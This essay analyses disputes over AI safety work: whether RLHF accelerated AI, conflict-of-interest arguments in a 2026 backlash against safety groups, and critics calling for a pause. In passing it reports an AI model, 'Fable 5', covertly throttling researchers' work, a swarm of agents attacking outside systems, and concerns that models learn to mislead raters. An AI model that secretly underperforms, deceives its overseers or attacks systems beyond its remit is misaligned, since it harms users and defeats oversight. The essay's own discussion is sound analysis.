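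Commenters pointed to two OpenAI models as a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised methods. It used RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had tried informal Turing tests on the older model used ChatGPT on the day it came out and found it clearly better at conversation.

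This comparison has two flaws. OpenAI may have changed the data as well as the method. The older model had also learned partly from answers that people rated highly, which some of the commenters would count as RLHF too. If they are right, the comparison can't show what a chatbot would be like without human ratings.

Both men may have been partly right about the products. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about what happens when millions of people try to make it misbehave, and tests on ordinary requests are a poor guide to that. RLHF could therefore have removed a commercial obstacle even if it improved the average answer only modestly.

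### From billions of dollars to weeks

The claim that RLHF made chatbots more useful is about as well supported as any in this dispute. But both men were guessing about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result.

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano thought this absurd. By that reasoning, he said, GPT-3, the transformer, Google's decisions and many other things would each get so much credit that the sum would far exceed the total variation in AI investment. He then volunteered a correction in Habryka's favour. The effects of independent causes add up as squares, so a hundred causes worth $10 billion each are consistent with a standard deviation of only $100 billion (√(100 × 10²) = 100).

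Habryka was counting investment very broadly, at $200–500 billion for 2023. By that count, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. He thought it might bring AGI forward by a week or two.

| | Effect of the whole ChatGPT release on AGI's arrival | Part due to RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 1–4 weeks sooner | Small |
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks sooner | At least half, so 4–8 weeks or more |

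Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft. In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to speed AI up, but not among the top ten.

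So two people who sounded irreconcilable differed by weeks or a few months. Neither estimate is close to the five years that people in forums sometimes attribute to Yudkowsky. But both date from early 2023, before most of the investment boom. According to *What Just Happened*, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Both estimates are probably much too low if ChatGPT caused that boom, but the delay without ChatGPT might have been short if it only brought the boom forward. Christiano expected people to notice how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. This is a better defense of releasing ChatGPT than of RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

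The other large unknown is who would have developed RLHF if safety researchers had not worked on it. Other researchers also had the idea, and Ouyang and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2019 that used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too and might have refused to work on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial use. He also noted that the only other lab with a comparable RLHF operation was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind's Sparrow is weak support for Christiano's view, because Irving, who worked on it, had come from OpenAI. The record doesn't establish that the other researchers who had the idea would soon have built a general-purpose chatbot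 with it.

### Whether safety research needed it

The InstructGPT paper reports some safety benefits. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but was not significantly less biased. These are real improvements in a product, but weak evidence about Christiano's worry that a much more capable system might learn to mislead the people rating it.

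His stronger argument was that RLHF would lead to better methods. Sam Marks of Anthropic agrees with him. Marks points out that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether any training on human ratings would have done as well. Ngo had argued in his essay that, to a first approximation, the better methods never came, and that Anthropic instead had AIs do more and more of the checking of AI behaviour. But Marks's point that researchers need a simple method for comparison is sound regardless of where he works.

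Christiano supplied the best evidence against his own case. He wrote that most of the follow-up work didn't do well with GPT-3 and only seemed to start working with later models, so safety researchers "could have just waited" for somebody else to build RLHF. He had expected debate to produce interesting results with models roughly a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need, which he called a big miscalculation. He also thought there was a better argument that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models in the first place than by working on RLHF. These admissions went against his interest in defending his own record, so they deserve more weight than his general conclusion that the work was worthwhile.

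Another worry is that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to look well behaved may reassure people without being safe. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. He seems right about researchers, but it is much harder to say whether politicians and the public would have been more alarmed if chatbots had generally behaved like Bing's.

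If RLHF was coming anyway, safety researchers deserve less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harms. If it would have arrived a year later without them, they are responsible for a year of earlier commercial use and can claim a year's head start on the harder problems, but not the whole value of RLHF. Christiano accepted that the timing was what counted, and told one critic that "doing things sooner matters a lot". If much of the follow-up work had to wait for bigger models, the head start was worth less than he had hoped.

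### Reading the same file from opposite sides

Christiano and Habryka had much the same evidence but came to different conclusions. Experiments on legal disputes suggest that having a side is enough to cause this kind of disagreement, even when everyone is honest.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe experiments in which people were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. The plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same case file, knew that the other side had read it too, and predicted what a judge who had seen the same material would award. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

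Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. As they read, people who know their side seem to give more weight to whatever helps it. This fits the finding that the gap shrank when people learned their side only after reading the file.

*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy on 98 business students, who earned a reward for predicting accurately. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783. When the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 49 pairs. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected it in their opponents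 but thought they were immune. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found self-serving judgments of fairness among lawyers as well as law students.

Christiano and Habryka chose their sides rather than being assigned them at random, perhaps for good reasons. But both had taken a side well before they saw how ChatGPT did. Christiano had spent years on RLHF, and Habryka had spent two years telling people it was dangerous. The experiments are no more reason to lower Habryka's estimate than to raise Christiano's.

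The mistakes in this dispute follow the same pattern. Christiano argued that imitation worked nearly as well but did not discuss the 73% result in a paper he had helped write. Habryka relied on a guess about Bing's training, and Ngo misread the GPT-3 comparison in a way that suited his history. People can make such mistakes without being dishonest, and a reader who already has a view of AI safety is likely to make similar ones. The experiments suggest that such a reader should write down the weaknesses in that view before deciding whose estimate to believe.

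## The September 2026 backlash against AI safety groups

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post Twitter thread. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. According to Huxiu's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, he left two months before he was due to receive more shares. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, soon publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

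Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that voters were already angry about data centres, and adds that self-reinforcing attention can amplify a false warning as readily as a true one. The size of its audience is therefore no evidence that Coxon was right.

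On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

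The reaction came within days. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, and the White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI until March, discussed on the All-In podcast whether the affair was a "doomer psyop". Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the safety movement, reported that Vice President Vance had likened the campaign to a possible Trojan horse for the largest companies. The stronger case against safety advocates doesn't depend on dishonesty, though the accusation that they were lying for money or power got most of the attention.

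### How a sincere rule can protect large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. One way to do this is to support rules that cost every company about the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits and safety paperwork cost each company $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 50%. The large company might then favour the rules even if they did nothing for safety.

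The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowing the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the bans because legal shops had to close. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. He added that anyone who is paid a salary or grant to spread alarm is probably a bootlegger too.

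In October 2025, while he was still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also complained of "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) traced largely to effective altruists. That same week, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, questioned the motives of some safety groups, as Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. One of Altman's executives was therefore on the accusers' side less than a year before Altman endorsed Amodei's plan.

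Regulatory capture has a precedent in the American meat industry. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts that the big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress strengthened inspection in 1906, the packers mainly fought over who would pay, and the Treasury kept paying. Smaller rivals then had to meet the federal requirements too. But inspection may also have benefited people who ate meat, so evidence that a rule helps large companies is only part of the case that it does harm.

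Matthew Petti's essay in Reason adds a charge about secrecy. He argues that AI companies and the people who warn about them share an almost religious belief in superintelligence, which leads both to want the technology kept in a few trusted hands. He says that if governments banned research they couldn't control, the public would understand less about AI and lose tools for defending itself against harmful uses. He also points out that even in the happy ending of *AI 2027*, the forecast whose website Lightcone built, the US government forces all the labs to consolidate under the president.

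This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone's finances. There is also at least one good example of safety measures causing secrecy. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, in The American Conservative, reports that researchers discovered in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic's model Fable 5 was covertly throttling their work. Anthropic responded by making the throttling visible rather than ending it.

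The evidence that fear has concentrated AI in fewer hands is weaker. In July 2026 a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. They included OpenAI and Google, which would be surprising if the leading labs were colluding against open models. Anthropic refused to sign, so the charge fits Anthropic better than it fits the leading labs as a group.

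Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed. Mozilla has long promoted open software, so the estimate favours its own cause, but it suggests that smaller rivals haven't been shut out yet. A narrow lead also gives the leading companies a motive to shut them out. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes this point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lack strong defences against cheaper competitors. He also says he believes many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", a concession that an anti-monopoly campaigner had little reason to volunteer.

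A draft law is better evidence than anyone's opinion about motives. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. Under the bill, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and an order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish their safety plans or report incidents.

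The bill supports the suspicion that a company may call for caution in public while writing rules that suit itself. But its rules are light, so it doesn't fit the version of regulatory capture in which large companies want heavy rules that start-ups can't afford. Wiblin's criticism of the bill also doesn't fit the idea that safety groups are fronts for Anthropic. He works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, and thought the bill would make it extremely hard to stop a company from doing something extremely dangerous.

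### What the competitors said, and what they sell

Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, was the best-known executive to attack the warnings. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, and said of the AI leaders who had raised the alarm that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong (2026) reported in Fortune. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. A coordinated slowdown could cost Nvidia a great deal of money. Huang's estimate is very weak evidence about the risk, because he would have had reason to dismiss the warnings whether or not he believed them.

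Huang's arguments can be judged without trusting him. He says that nobody has solid grounds for a number like 10%, which is true, but the same objection applies equally to 0%. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but the number of radiologists later reached a record high. This is a fair warning about confident experts but weak evidence about extinction, because a forecast about hospital jobs can fail for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

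At the All-In Summit in September, Huang also proposed that several independent bodies should inspect the labs with the most computing power, much as auditors inspect a company's accounts. These labs are among his best customers. His proposal is close to the first step of Amodei's plan, but he thinks the plan's premise is nonsense, so his support is better evidence for outside inspection than Amodei's is.

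Mark Zuckerberg made his clearest statement on the subject much earlier, in 2017, when he said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models would be safer and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies, which is close to Petti's position. He also wrote there that selling access to models isn't Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, so releasing a model costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and a rule against open models would hurt Meta more. In 2025, however, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released as they approached superintelligence. This concedes part of his own argument, so it deserves more attention than his praise for openness.

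The executives who supported Amodei had interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its head, asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also rents data-centre capacity from Musk, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman announced on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because safety worries made it "ill-advised". He may have given up very little, since OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027.

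### Ten thousand posts

In a study published in Model Republic, a newsletter about the AI industry, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the backlash. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted it. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising the evaluation group METR. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after Coxon resigned.

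He concluded that an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced and promoted much of this. His list includes the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, and two political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

Innovation Council Action is the harder of the two groups to judge. It launched in March 2026 under a former White House deputy chief of staff, with praise from Sacks and a claimed $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found an active Twitter account but no record of political spending. Johnston calls the group industry-affiliated, but it doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money, if any, comes from AI companies. It may represent the White House more than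 the industry.

Leading the Future's public backers include Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the backers have given or promised more than $140 million, according to *The Influence Machine*. In practice this money helps candidates who oppose enforceable safety rules. So while Altman was endorsing outside evaluators, his company's president was funding opponents of such rules. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that the large labs are running a single campaign for regulation.

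Johnston concedes that some of the heaviest posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, have no known ties to the industry, and that a few critics are on the left. He also grants that many well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI. One of these, Public First Action, has passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic also gave it $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. By June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $22 million on the midterm campaigns and Public First more than $13 million.

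Johnston's newsletter belongs to The Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies and says it wants to "counter corporate propaganda". Its work depends on there being corporate propaganda, much as Nvidia's business depends on demand for chips. Readers should therefore treat his study like Huang's interview and trust the parts that others could check. Anyone can look up who posted what and when, and most of the affiliations are public, but any conclusion about whether the posts were a coordinated campaign is an inference.

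The spike in attacks after Coxon's thread is poor evidence that someone organised them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that attacks would rise sharply if someone were organising them, and an 85% chance if thousands of annoyed people were reacting separately. Both numbers are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.12, which would move a reader who thought coordination was 40% likely to 43%. Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the attacks, so he can describe the loudest critics but not the share of all critics who have a stake. He would also have needed to run the same analysis on the accounts praising Coxon.

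Better evidence would be payment records, or identical wording from people who don't know each other. *The Influence Machine* describes something of this kind, a campaign that an affiliate of Leading the Future planned, in which lifestyle influencers would share opinions on AI without their audience seeing who had paid. The evidence in Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* is weaker. One participant in an earlier campaign recruited for a company that pays influencers, which the newsletter acknowledged was "not a smoking gun".

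The opponents made a very similar case in the other direction. In a July letter, some 1,300 lab employees asked the government to help pace AI. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces the letter's organisers to effective altruist groups. Its evidence includes an old forum account, a 2016 conference talk and a donation to a political committee that Anthropic's allies also supported. People who have worked on AI risk for ten years are bound to have such connections, whether or not they planned anything together.

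Sacks also had a list of coincidences. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* reports that, according to Sacks, an acquaintance saw The Wall Street Journal's article on Coxon online 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The newspaper has since updated the article, so nobody can check this, yet Malone News repeats it as fact. If it is true, Coxon or someone close to him had probably briefed a reporter in advance, which is common for announcements. Coxon told The Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote his resignation before posting it. A blog post about that interview, Althouse (2026), *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, quibbles with the wording. In the comments, one reader asks a good question for both sides, namely why anyone thinks coordinated campaigns come only from people who don't believe what they say.

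### Who held the view before the money

Scott Alexander's test is whether people gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and Amodei passes it most easily. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped the companies could cooperate.

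Alexander adds that experts without a company to protect are just as worried, and that several people gave up money to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked losing $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. The blogger TheZvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that labs discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, and would hardly do so if the fear were marketing. I find this less convincing, because a company might well want its chief executive to discuss danger in a careful essay and its engineers to keep quiet. According to openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that these worries are decades older than the companies, but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote a product.

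Alexander is right that the fear came first, but the proposal to slow down came later. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He changed his mind in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares. He gives two reasons for the timing, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems in July. Those reasons may well be enough to justify the timing, but the 2013 debate is not evidence for them.

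The same test is harder on most of his opponents.

| View | Early record | Stake at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: superintelligence could destroy humanity | 2013 | None in AI |
| Amodei: AI companies should slow down | 2026 | Head of Anthropic |
| Altman: superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence | 2015 | Investor in start-ups, but OpenAI didn't exist |
| Zuckerberg: doomsday talk is irresponsible | 2017 | Facebook had run an AI laboratory since 2013 |
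| Huang: talk of AI doom is unfounded | By 2023 | Nvidia was already selling AI chips |
| Andreessen: AI fears serve a cartel | 2023 | His firm was investing in AI |
| Sacks: Anthropic uses fear to capture regulators | 2025 | Technology investor and White House adviser |
| Melanie Mitchell: fear of superintelligence is misplaced | 2019 | None in an AI company |

Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how machines and people form concepts, passes the test most clearly. She told readers of The New York Times in 2019 not to be scared of superintelligent AI, and she had no AI company to protect. But she argued that the fear is mistaken, not that the people who hold it have made the world worse. Petti has no obvious money at stake either, but his magazine has opposed most regulation for decades. A reader could have predicted that it would publish an essay against this regulation too, which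 makes the essay weak evidence even if nobody paid for it.

Failing the test doesn't prove bad faith, because some people were already rich when they came to the subject. Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, long before anyone would have asked a chip designer about extinction, so he never had a chance to state his view before he had a stake. Andreessen, who has invested in technology for most of his career, is in a similar position. The test can still clear people who came to the subject early and poor, as Amodei did.

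Clearing Amodei of bad faith also doesn't show that his plan would do any good, or that the safety movement has. In Yandle's story the Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers still made money. Dossier, one of the harshest critics, had accused Amodei of building a cartel. Its *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most "doomers" are sincere but still says they would do great harm. Alexander's essay is a strong answer to people who think the warnings are a trick, but Petti's argument about secrecy and concentration doesn't depend on the motives of anyone at Anthropic.

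### What money does to conclusions

Medical researchers have measured how much a financial interest changes what people publish. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence group Cochrane, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

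The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as other studies' conclusions did. Some of the overall gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

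A made-up example shows how much a ratio of 1.34 could weaken a favourable conclusion as evidence. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent researchers reach a favourable conclusion about 80% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Their overall rate is 55%, and a favourable conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Sponsorship raises the overall rate to 1.34 × 55%, or about 74%. If sponsorship turns the same share of unfavourable conclusions into favourable ones for both kinds of drug, the rates become 88% and 59%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. A reader who thought a drug had a 40% chance of working would raise that to 64% after a favourable independent study and to 50% after a favourable sponsored one. The sponsored study is therefore worth reading even on the pessimistic assumption that the whole gap is bias.

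Money could have a larger effect on opinion pieces than on clinical trials, because no trial protocol or patient data constrains the author. Henry Stelfox and colleagues (1998) classified 70 articles, including reviews and letters, by the side each took in a dispute over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, a class of blood-pressure drugs. Among authors who defended the drugs, 96% had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Mapping those ties, as Johnston mapped the ties of AI's defenders, would have produced a far more striking picture than his.

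Dismissing authors because they had money from the manufacturers would have been misleading, since they turned out to be at least partly right about the medicine. In 2002 ALLHAT, a trial with more than 33,000 patients, found that the calcium-channel blocker amlodipine prevented heart attacks about as well as an older diuretic, although more patients on amlodipine developed heart failure.

The ties don't show that money changed anyone's mind, either. A drug company can hire a doctor who already likes its drug instead of bribing a sceptic, and political funders can do the same. The donors behind Leading the Future can find people who have always disliked regulation, and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation can find people who have always feared AI. Both groups would be sincere, and would have said much the same without a grant, but less often and to fewer people. If an affiliate of Leading the Future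 pays fifty influencers who already dislike regulation to post about its dangers, a reader who has seen one post learns very little from the other forty-nine.

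## Critics who want AI stopped or the industry curbed

While Sacks and his allies accuse the AI safety movement of holding the industry back, other critics accuse it of helping the industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that "humanists" should lead the opposition because effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, the essay came out on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public.

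The ties are easy to check. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts that he was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too, as does Joe Carlsmith, who led an Open Philanthropy team that investigated how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI.

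It's less clear that these ties stop the movement from opposing the industry. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has advertised many jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. But its podcast host, Wiblin, said in 2026 that those companies and Google DeepMind had all had scandals that "warranted giving them hell", and he wanted more staff to object loudly or quit. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for LawZero, which an industry front would be unlikely to do, since the nonprofit's head now tells safety-minded researchers to leave the leading labs.

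Williams's conclusion is about who should lead, so "humanists" would gain standing if readers believed it. This gain is a reason to check the ties, most of which are public, and to be more careful about the word "too".

### Campaigners for a halt

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. She was an effective altruist organiser for a decade, and says that taking up the campaign forced her to quit her job at the research group Rethink Priorities. She argues that AI companies need talented staff and a good reputation, and that the effective altruism movement supplies both. Elmore calls the average effective altruist complicit in "safetywashing" OpenAI and Anthropic, or making them look safer than they are. She thinks technical safety work will become meaningful only after a halt, when outside regulators have real power over the companies.

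Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* combines this verdict with an appeal for donations. PauseAI US had three staff and a planned budget of $440,000, and Elmore wanted to raise $1 million. Many of her readers on the effective altruism forum donate to AI safety, and if they decided that safety research was helping the companies, PauseAI would be an obvious alternative. But she also told those readers that they had "lost the plot", which is an unusual way to ask for donations. One reader thought she was driving away sympathisers, while another thought her bluntness attracted people disillusioned with the movement. An outsider can't tell whether the post lost her more support than it gained.

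Elmore did deal with Open Philanthropy herself. She writes that in 2023 it gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, and that she now knows it was lying to her because it served Anthropic's interests. She is a good witness to the refusal, but she doesn't explain how she learned the motive, and there is at least one innocent explanation. *What Just Happened* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that willingness to pause will be worth much more later, when AI is more dangerous, and that pausing early could use it up. A funder who believed this would have turned Elmore down even if Anthropic had never existed. (Ngo doesn't find such arguments convincing. He is keener on the pause campaigners than on the rest of the field because they have shown more courage, though he doubts that they have thought clearly enough about politics.)

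Elmore's accusations against individuals carry less weight because she makes so many of them. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that she called Carlsmith a "sellout" when he announced his move. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she made similar accusations against Shapira, who was interviewing her, and Yudkowsky, who has publicly called for AI development to be shut down. To use invented numbers, if she would accuse 95% of the prominent people who had sold out and 75% of those who hadn't, an accusation would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

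Elmore's complaint that effective altruists dismiss a pause is easier to test. One forum reader pointed out that PauseAI had ranked very well in the previous year's donation election, in which forum users voted on how to divide a pot of money, though it narrowly missed getting any. Elmore's posts on AI had mostly scored well too. She replied that younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, and that the resistance comes from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Both could be right, but the core community's support matters more to a campaign that needs large grants.

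Elmore has also had support from a former OpenAI employee. When she attacked effective altruists' "corrupt relationships" with the industry in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, the former employee commented that they agreed with the gist. They wrote that the companies had made it "cool to race forward" and that money and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. They admitted to having struggled with this at OpenAI, which is good evidence of how one person was affected and some evidence of what working there was like.

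These critics also argue that Anthropic's founders acted as moderate accelerationists, people who want AI to advance quickly but with somewhat more care. While at OpenAI, they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, without which there might have been no ChatGPT. Then they started a competitor. They expressed concern about the risks throughout, but campaigners ask what they did differently because of it. Ngo makes a similar point about Amodei, who in his view helped to create, while at OpenAI, the race that he now says Anthropic must be in. The models and dates are on record, so readers can assess the argument without knowing anyone's private beliefs. But it applies mainly to a few founders and the safety researchers who helped them, and hardly at all to those who spent the same years trying to get AI regulated.

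### Yoshua Bengio's appeal to lab staff

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who made deep learning work, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". The next month he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

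Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, which wants to build a safer kind of AI and needs the same researchers as the leading labs. The page for *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview, advertised LawZero's vacancies when it came out. It also mentioned critics who fear that his system will arrive too late to matter, because the leading companies are moving so fast and matching them costs so much. Any good researcher who leaves a lab could therefore help LawZero both by slowing a competitor and by joining the staff.

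LawZero has less reason to compete for the movement's money than it used to. Fortune (2025) reported that its first $30 million came from donors including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group. Canada and Germany have since announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*. Bengio also feared AI before LawZero existed, since he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But he advised people to leave the labs after he had jobs to fill, so his earlier warning shows only that he didn't invent the danger to benefit LawZero.

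He admits in his letter that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", playing down his colleagues' warnings so that he could go on doing work he loved. This is believable, but that work was making AI more capable, so his admission doesn't show that the colleagues who warned him did any harm. He seems to wish he had listened to them sooner. His advice doesn't mean that safety work has done more harm than good either, because a safety researcher might have done good at a lab in 2021 and still be right to leave in 2026.

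### Gebru, Torres and the critique of ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres blame the movement's ideas. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher who used to write as a longtermist, someone who thinks shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. In 2024 they published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

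Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision in which technology remakes humanity and creates a utopia, and that they inherited much of this vision from twentieth-century eugenics. They say the vision is why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. They also argue that because AGI has no defined purpose, nobody can test it for safety as engineers test a bridge or a medical device. In their view, talk of "safe AGI" then helps companies avoid answering for the harm they are already doing to marginalised people. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

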